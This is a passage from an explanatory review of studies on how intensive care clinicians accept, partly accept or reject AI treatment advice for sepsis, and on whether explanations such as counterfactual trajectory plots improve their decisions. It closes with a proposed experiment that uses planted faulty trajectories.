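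Clinicians may mistake a simulated blood pressure line for a record more easily than they would a score, because the line has the same form as the patient's real readings, but none of these studies tested this.

### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in the transcripts of clinicians responding to recommendations. The most common was to accept only part of the advice, although the researchers had expected clinicians to accept or reject each recommendation as a whole.

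| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did over three decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed the advice completely or decided for themselves |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

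The 12 negotiators made 36 decisions with AI advice. The advice had no influence on 18 of these, and in 14 the negotiators agreed with it about fluids or vasopressors but not both. They discussed the recommended dose in 12 decisions, usually to reject it. They were more willing to follow unexpected advice when the patient seemed fairly stable. They also rated the AI more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8).

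Advice could also affect clinicians who did not follow it. One gave only fluids but said that the AI's recommendation for vasopressors had prompted more thought than usual about starting them. Seniority does not explain the patterns, because both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians. Each clinician made only three decisions, so some might have fallen into a different group with other patients.

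Timing makes it hard to measure how often clinicians agree with the model. One clinician did not object to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see how the patient responded. This counts as disagreement under the researchers' measure, even though the patient might have received the drug within the same four-hour step. Several clinicians would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally check within an hour or two whether fluid has helped. A rollout that moves in four-hour steps cannot show that early response.

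Partial acceptance is a particular problem for trajectory plots because a rollout assumes that the patient receives the policy's exact doses at every step. If a clinician accepts the recommended vasopressor dose but doubles the fluid, the patient gets a different one of the 25 actions, and the plotted path no longer applies. Few of the clinicians in this study would have delivered the care that such a plot describes.

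A study could measure partial acceptance by asking for a dose before and after the advice:

share of advice adopted = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A clinician who planned to give 1,000 millilitres, saw a recommendation of 250 and settled on 700 would have moved 40 percent of the way toward the recommendation. A study that recorded only whether the clinician followed the recommendation would show no effect.

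This requires hiding the advice until the clinician has answered. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) list this delay among 12 common designs they found in 43 papers. Nine of the 12 health professionals they interviewed thought the delay might be particularly useful for novices, but three warned that urgent predictions, such as a high risk of sepsis, should appear at once.

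Partial acceptance also occurred beyond these 24 clinicians. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the 228 American critical care physicians in its experiment adapted advice, most often when they saw a single recommended treatment.

### What a clinician can find out at the bedside

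Eleven of the 24 clinicians said a helpful next step would be to gather more information at the bedside. They mentioned physical examination, ultrasound and raising the patient's legs. Raising the legs moves blood towards the heart, so it shows whether extra fluid is likely to help before anyone gives it. Three also wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

Nobody in the published account mentions the patient's wishes, perhaps because the case summaries gave only generic information. Those wishes can matter as much as any measurement, as they did for the man with lung cancer, who decided with his doctors against further aggressive treatment.

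Bedside knowledge can justify overruling a model even when the model is right about the average patient. About half of all fluid treatments fail to increase the heart's output, according to research cited by Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*. Suppose that half the patients in one state would respond to fluid, and that survival rates, invented here, are as follows:

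| Patients | Survival with fluid | Survival without fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to fluid (half) | 80% | 70% |
| Do not respond (half) | 60% | 75% |
| All | 70% | 72.5% |

A model that cannot distinguish the two groups should recommend no fluid, since withholding it from everyone achieves 72.5 percent and giving it to everyone achieves 70. A clinician who raises each patient's legs and gives fluid only to those who respond achieves 77.5 percent. When this clinician gives fluid to a responder against the model's recommendation, the decision is right for that patient, even though no fluid is still the better single recommendation for the two groups combined.

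The same missing information can also make the model wrong about the group. Suppose the doctors in the records had already tested patients this way without writing down the result. Among their patients, 80 percent of those who got fluid survived, and 75 percent of those who did not. A model trained on these records would recommend fluid for everyone, and following that recommendation would lower survival from 77.5 to 70 percent. Its rollouts would show patients doing well after fluid, including those whom fluid would harm.

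A participant in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study described a sensible way to handle disagreement about fluid: go to the patient, raise the legs, do an ultrasound and then decide. Participants could not do this in the study, where they had roughly the same information as the model, so their comments describe how they would use bedside knowledge but cannot show that it would have improved their choices. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic simulation in which doctors could examine a mannequin before prescribing.

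### Weak reasons for rejecting advice

Clinicians also rejected advice because it conflicted with usual practice, not because of anything they had seen at the bedside. Eight of the 24 expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which generally recommend fluids before vasopressors. One rejected a recommendation, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Another began to lose trust in the system when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low.

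These objections may have been correct, but the evidence for giving fluids first is weak, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite research suggesting that early vasopressors may help some patients. Clinicians have good reason to check the patient and the data behind an unusual recommendation, but being unusual doesn't by itself make the recommendation wrong.

Five participants used their own practice as the standard. One said the AI was not useful if it started far from what they would do themselves. Another distrusted what other doctors do, so advice that matched common practice was suspect too. If clinicians can reject advice for being either unusual or ordinary, their rejection is weak evidence about whether the advice is good.

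The participant who distrusted other doctors suggested that a system could win clinicians over by agreeing with their decisions 95 percent of the time. Such a system might save work at night, but the level of agreement would not show that its decisions were better in the other 5 percent of cases. Other participants wanted a randomised trial, which could show whether patients did better when clinicians had the system's advice.

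Sivaraman and colleagues could not determine who was right about any of the four patients. They compared each decision with the model's advice, the original doctor's treatment and the usual choice of the attending physicians, but none of these is known to be correct. For one 63-year-old woman, the original doctor had increased the vasopressor and left fluids unchanged. The model recommended more fluid and no change in the vasopressor, as did most of the attending physicians who treated her without seeing its advice. A clinician who disagrees with the model may therefore also be disagreeing with other clinicians.

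Clinicians may be more open to AI advice when guidelines leave more room for judgement. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considering a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as the first fluids. They were more receptive to it for later fluids and for choosing a vasopressor, often only if they could trust the data. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern.

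### Doctors and nurses in London

Micocci and colleagues, a group that includes developers of the AI Clinician, interviewed intensive care staff at three London hospitals. They give the number of participants as nine in the abstract but as eight (five clinicians and three nurses) in the methods section. In one part of the study, participants planned treatment for a 45-year-old woman at three points in her stay, saw the AI's recommendation each time, and said whether they would change their plan. The AI recommended about two to six times as much fluid as she had actually received, and at most about a third of the vasopressor dose.

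The nurses tended to agree with part of the advice. A junior nurse partly accepted the vasopressor recommendation but rejected the extra fluid, because the patient was passing little urine and might become overloaded. Another nurse wanted to reduce fluids once blood pressure had reached its target. A senior nurse was willing to start the recommended treatment but could not see why the AI would continue a small dose of vasopressor after that.

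These objections differ from the ones about ultrasound or appearance, because the AI Clinician's data include urine output and blood pressure. The nurses and the model both used this information, but the nurses were treating towards a blood pressure target, while the model is rewarded only for survival at 90 days. A trajectory plot could help with the senior nurse's question by showing what the model predicts with and without the small dose, though the prediction might still be wrong.

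A first-year doctor said that on a night shift, the AI's advice would be worth following only if it was sensible and matched the doctor's own view, and that a colleague's opinion would still be preferable. Advice used this way could make a doctor more confident but could not correct a mistake. The interviews covered only one patient, so they cannot show how often staff would react like this.

### A counterfactual explanation in words

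In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. Four of them saw recommendations explained by a decision tree, a table of probabilities for each action, or a counterfactual text saying how the situation would have to change for another action to be appropriate, and they preferred the tree.

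The counterfactual text did not describe what would happen to the patient after the other action, so this is not evidence for or against trajectory plots. Members of the research team also wrote the recommendations by hand, and nobody tested whether the explanations improved understanding or led people to rely on the advice appropriately. One advantage of a tree is that a clinician who disagrees can find the exact branch where the disagreement begins, which isn't possible with a simulated path.

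### Plotted risks and what-if tools

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a display that looks more like a trajectory plot. Their program, AICare, draws a curve of a patient's predicted risk at each visit. The risk is death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. The curve does not predict what would happen under other treatment.

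Sixteen clinicians in China each assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five without. Their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare. The accuracy comparison covers only eight of them, all at one hospital, whose accuracy rose from 62.5 to 72.5 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that the display raised clinicians' confidence is stronger than the evidence that it raised their accuracy.

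In screen recordings of 12 participants, the senior clinicians inspected points on the curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the three juniors. Such checking can expose some errors. One chief physician lost trust when AICare's written summary cited a digestive disease that was not in the patient's data. A junior doctor also pointed out that the system has "observational blind spots", such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state.

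Zhu and colleagues plan to let clinicians change a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes. Sheng and colleagues call this design "what-if analysis" and found it in several existing systems. A kidney specialist with 30 years of experience told them that he could adjust a patient's drugs and doses to see how this would affect blood pressure. That use assumes the tool models the drugs' causal effects, which a program trained only to predict may not do.

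Suppose patients on one blood pressure drug have an average systolic pressure of 135 and patients on two have an average of 150, because doctors add a second drug when the first is not enough. If a program has learned only this pattern, adding a second drug on the screen will raise the predicted pressure by 15 points, even though the drug lowers it. Sheng and colleagues warn that changing blood pressure while holding heart rate fixed can give inaccurate results because the two tend to move together. Changing both would make the imaginary patient more realistic, but the prediction would still be confounded by doctors' reasons for adding the second drug.

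They also recommend drawing a patient's past readings and forecast in a similar style on one chart, so that clinicians can see how the two connect. This works well for an ordinary forecast, which clinicians can check against the patient's next readings. Drawing counterfactual trajectories in the same style would make values that nobody can check look like recorded ones.

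## Controlled experiments: whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Think-aloud studies can reveal why a clinician accepts or rejects advice, but measuring what an explanation adds requires a controlled experiment in which clinicians judge comparable patients with and without the explanation. These experiments measure four outcomes, and it is easy to treat one as evidence for another.

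Suppose a doctor plans to give 500 millilitres of fluid, sees a model recommend 200 with a chart explaining why, and settles on 300. She may like the chart and understand the model better. Researchers could test her understanding by asking her to predict the model's advice for another patient. The chart changed her decision if she would have chosen a different dose after seeing the recommendation alone, and it improved her decision only if 300 millilitres is better for the patient than that dose.

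Better decisions are the outcome that matters most to patients but the hardest to measure, because researchers have to know which decision was right. Nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis, so the experiments closest to the AI Clinician mostly measured whether decisions changed. The experiments that scored accuracy dealt with antidepressants and diagnoses.

### Advice with and without an explanation

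Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Every doctor used four displays, each with different patients:

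- the patient's data alone
- the data and a plot of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and a list of five measurements as an explanation

Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for each patient across displays. The table gives the average difference from the doses chosen when doctors saw only the data.

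| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with AI advice but not with other doctors' doses. The explanation had no measurable effect beyond that of the advice.

These figures measure the size of each difference, whether the dose rose or fell, so chance alone would produce some difference. For example, if individual doctors' doses had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres per hour, the averages of two groups of 20 doctors with identical information would typically differ by about 50 millilitres per hour. The advice therefore probably moved doctors' doses by less than the 90 in the table.

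The explanation was also weak. It ranked the patient's measurements by how close they were to the average for the patient's state, so a sodium level typical of that state could top the list even if it had nothing to do with the recommended dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. A plot of rollouts is much more specific about treatment, so it might influence doctors more, whether or not it is accurate.

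Doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice, so researchers could not have used the ratings to tell whether the explanations changed decisions.

Doctors' doses also varied more from one another when the advised dose was higher than usual, and less when it was lower. A policy that recommends more vasopressor than doctors usually give, as the AI Clinician's does, could therefore make treatment less consistent.

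### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same research group later tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the doctors' decisions, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) reports where 19 of them looked. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

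Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers had made up the advice, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be given automatically. They said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 percent for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, so about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have been neither stopped nor referred. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse also argued for the advice, and two junior doctors who had planned to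 stop the treatment changed their minds.

In a hospital, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe ones and 28 of the 95 safe ones. Some of those 28 refusals might be justified, since a safe dose is not necessarily the best one. But a hospital could not assume that every refusal meant the model had made a dangerous mistake.

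The experiment cannot show whether explanations helped doctors reject unsafe advice, because every recommendation came with the same four kinds:

- how much better the model rated the recommended dose than the alternatives
- how the model expected short-term mortality to change after a change in dose
- the five measurements that contributed most to the advice
- the three training examples that had influenced the model most

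Of the explanations tested in these experiments, the mortality prediction is the closest to a counterfactual trajectory. It gives an outcome under different treatment, but not the path to that outcome. Doctors saw all four explanations together, so the prediction's separate effect is unknown.

Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. The paper attributes this increase almost entirely to the recommendation and finds no clear increase in attention to the explanations. The average for the explanations did rise from 75 to 94, an increase of 25 percent, compared with 37 percent for the whole screen. This rise was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one, so the paper's conclusion is less certain than it sounds.

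Studying the explanations more closely might not have helped the doctors, because for each patient the researchers used the same explanations with both the safe and the unsafe advice. A doctor could notice that an explanation did not fit the recommended dose, but the explanation contained no sign of the error. Rollouts do change with the recommended treatment, so they could show something implausible after a bad dose.

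The doctors also didn't look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had just assessed the patient, so they may not have needed to. Relying on memory would be riskier with a trajectory plot, since only the notes showed that the prediction for the man with lung cancer was false.

### When the advice is wrong but plausible

Two older experiments measured accuracy and used errors that were harder to spot than an extreme dose. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients described in short case summaries. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing one of the best drugs, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for one of the worst.

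Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with simulated advice, which was correct in eight cases and incorrect in four. Without advice, the average score was 0.357.

| Explanation shown with the advice | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four relevant facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
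| Prescribing rules of thumb written by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, correct advice raised the score to 0.384, but this gain was not statistically significant. Incorrect advice lowered the score to 0.299, a significant loss. The two effects cancelled out, leaving an average of 0.356 with advice. A clinician who always followed the advice would have scored 0.667.

From these averages, it is possible to estimate how often advice would have to be correct to do more good than harm. If it is correct a share r of the time, its average benefit is

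0.027 × r − 0.058 × (1 − r),

which is positive only when r is above about 68 percent. The estimate is rough because the gain from correct advice is uncertain, but it shows how a model that is right more often than the clinicians can still fail to help them.

None of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from incorrect advice. The score was lowest with the four facts from the patient's history, and this was the only explanation for which it was significantly lower than without advice. However, the scores did not differ significantly between explanations, so the experiment does not show that these facts made the errors worse.

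Every list of recommended drugs also included predicted outcomes. The top drug always had a predicted 70 to 80 percent chance that the patient would still be taking it after three months, even when the recommendation was wrong. Jacobs and colleagues did not test the advice without these predictions, so how much the predictions contributed is unknown. A trajectory plot could mislead in the same way, because a policy's bad recommendation can come with rollouts that end in survival.

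Clinicians' confidence barely reflected these differences in accuracy, averaging between 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5 whether they received no advice, correct advice or incorrect advice. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the advice as more useful but followed it less. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity.

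The 5 percent figure is close to chance, since choosing at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4 percent of the time. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and paid each one with a $20 gift card, so some may have answered without reading the cases carefully. Careless answers would make the effects of both good and bad advice look smaller than they are.

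Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues studied diagnosis rather than treatment in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 2022 and early 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only the model's predictions, and the others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced each prediction.

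The researchers used reasonably accurate models and deliberately biased ones, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians were 73 percent accurate without AI.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias: for a model that relied on age, they could highlight low bone density, which has no bearing on pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps were still much less accurate than clinicians without AI. The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by about 2 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of additional harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so a modest protective effect is possible but far from certain.

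The doctors in the 2025 simulation study were much better at rejecting bad advice, but this may reflect the study's design rather than an improvement among clinicians since the earlier experiments. The unsafe recommendations they saw were extreme, whereas a mistaken diagnosis or second-rate antidepressant can look reasonable. They also chose their own doses before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to adopt it. A learned policy's errors could be obvious or plausible. The 848 millilitres of fluid for the woman recovering from heart surgery might have alarmed many doctors, but a slightly excessive dose of vasopressor would be easier to accept.

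Average accuracy also measures only indirectly how often clinicians adopt an AI's error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised simulation designed to measure this directly, by checking whether physicians submit a diagnosis that matches an incorrect AI suggestion they can see. The researchers expected AI assistance to increase both correct diagnoses and errors of this kind.

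### Three kinds of explanation compared

None of these experiments included a counterfactual explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactual explanations with two other common kinds of explanation. The model in the study predicts whether a patient on an ordinary hospital ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants were 39 clinicians from two American health systems, including 21 nurses and 17 physicians.

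Each clinician assessed five synthetic patients whom the model had classed as high risk, and saw three explanations for each in random order:

- An attribution explanation scores how much each measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.
- A counterfactual explanation shows how the measurements would have to differ for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold.
- A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction high, such as a heart rate above 92 together with a breathing rate above 20.

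Before seeing any explanation, clinicians ranked the five measurements they considered most important to the patient's risk. After each explanation, they could revise the ranking. They also rated their agreement, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), that the explanation had increased their trust in the model, that it had improved their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation itself.

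| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of ranking changes | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did significantly better than the other two on all four measures, although the differences in the ratings were small. When clinicians rated each kind of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. They still said that attribution had influenced them more.

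Written comments were much less favourable to the counterfactuals. Of 23 comments about them, 15 were negative and 4 positive, while 15 of the 24 comments on attribution were positive. Yet 18 clinicians wanted more than one kind of explanation together, and 15 of them included counterfactuals in the combination they preferred. Clinicians may find counterfactuals more useful alongside other explanations than on their own.

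The ranking task probably favoured attribution. Clinicians had to rank the most important measurements, and attribution explanations score measurements by importance. The attribution explanations also showed more measurements, an average of 5.6 per patient compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals. Asking clinicians what would have to change for the patient to be at lower risk might have favoured the counterfactuals.

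Brown and colleagues had no correct ranking for comparison, so more ranking changes do not mean better judgement. A clinician could have moved an important measurement down the list. Clinicians also rated their own understanding, and in Celar and Byrne's experiments, lay participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict what the app would do. All five patients in Brown and colleagues' study were realistic high-risk cases, so the experiment could not test whether any explanation helped clinicians notice a wrong prediction.

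### Changing a measurement or changing a treatment

Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals look similar to a trajectory plot. A blue line shows the patient's recorded heart rate or blood pressure over time, and a red dotted line shows altered values. The method takes these values from another patient's record because substituting them lowers the model's risk score. The red line therefore shows how the model's risk score depends on its inputs. It does not predict what would have happened to the patient under a different treatment, as a counterfactual trajectory does.

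One of their examples shows how dangerous it could be to mistake a statement about the model for treatment advice. To bring the patient below the high-risk threshold, the explanation lowers the heart rate, breathing rate and amount of oxygen delivered, and raises the blood pressure. This describes the model correctly, because its predicted risk does fall with these changes. Doctors give more oxygen to sicker patients, so a model can use high oxygen delivery as a sign of danger. But someone who followed the red line would turn down the oxygen of a patient who might need it.

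The 2026 results apply only partly to trajectory plots because these counterfactuals concern the model, not the treatment. The results suggest that clinicians may find paired lines harder to interpret than a list of important measurements, and that a combined display is worth testing. They don't show whether clinicians would believe a false claim about treatment.

### The missing experiment

A brief search of two research databases for 2025 and 2026 found no controlled study in which clinicians read plotted counterfactual trajectories from a learned policy. In the closest work, clinicians or researchers judged simulated trajectories in other ways.

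In *Physiology as Topology* (2026), three clinicians rated the plausibility of simulated courses of digestive illness without knowing which of three methods had produced them. Each method supplied 80 courses, and the highest-rated method averaged 4.31 out of 5. Like other plausibility ratings, these do not show how often the clinicians would have accepted a course that was wrong.

*Beyond static risk scores* (2026) compares a simulator's suggestions for preparing patients for surgery with what clinicians actually did. Among patients who did well, the suggestions matched clinicians' actions 76.2 percent of the time in one database and 71.8 percent in another. The paper states that this agreement does not estimate clinical benefit. It also does not show how clinicians would have responded to the simulations.

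A direct experiment would show clinicians correct and deliberately faulty trajectories, with and without the patient's notes, and measure how well they detect the faults. But it is difficult to decide which trajectories are correct for a real patient. Akagi and colleagues left treatment changes out of their simulations partly because there is no widely accepted way to evaluate them.

Synthetic patients would solve this problem, as they did in Oberst and Sontag's test of the policy that could not see glucose levels. A simulator with known rules could produce the correct trajectories, and researchers could plant faults in the others. A clinician could write notes for each patient from the full simulated record, including facts hidden from the policy. The faults could resemble those that Ji and colleagues found:

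| Planted fault | Detectable from the plot alone? | Detectable with the notes? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient leaves intensive care on a large dose of vasopressor | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure does not respond to a large dose for eight hours | Yes | Yes |
| The patient recovers although an untreated cancer should have been fatal | No | Yes |
| A rare treatment looks effective because all six patients who received it survived | No | No |

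The last fault would test the limits of clinical review. If clinicians could not detect it with the notes, researchers could also show them how many similar patients had received the treatment and see whether detection improved.

Scoring should take false alarms into account, because a clinician who rejects every plot will catch every fault. Let H be the share of faulty trajectories that clinicians call faulty, and F the share of correct ones that they call faulty. A standard measure of how well they tell the two apart is

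d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Someone who rejects 90 percent of both kinds scores zero. The doctors in the simulation suite, who stopped 83 percent of unsafe and 29 percent of safe recommendations, would score about 1.5. Clinicians should also have to say what is wrong with a plot, so that a correct guess for the wrong reason does not count.

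The experiment need not be very large. If all judgements were independent, detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 percent in the share of faults found would take about 90 judgements with notes and 90 without. Sixty doctors who each judged two faulty plots with notes and two without would provide 120 of each, which leaves some allowance for similarity between answers from the same doctor. Recruiting sixty doctors seems feasible, since Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 for a longer task.

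Doctors asked to find faults would be more suspicious than they are at work, so a second group could choose doses before and after seeing the same plots, without being warned that some were faulty. A third group could see the recommended doses without any plots. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether faulty trajectories make bad advice more persuasive, and whether correct ones help doctors accept good advice.

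Researchers should also record whether doctors consult the notes. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues that final decisions do not show whether people went back to the original evidence. If doctors caught the cancer fault when they read the notes but rarely opened them, putting the main diagnoses beside the plot might help more than redrawing its lines. If they read the notes and still missed the fault, the hospital would need someone to review the trajectories before doctors saw them.
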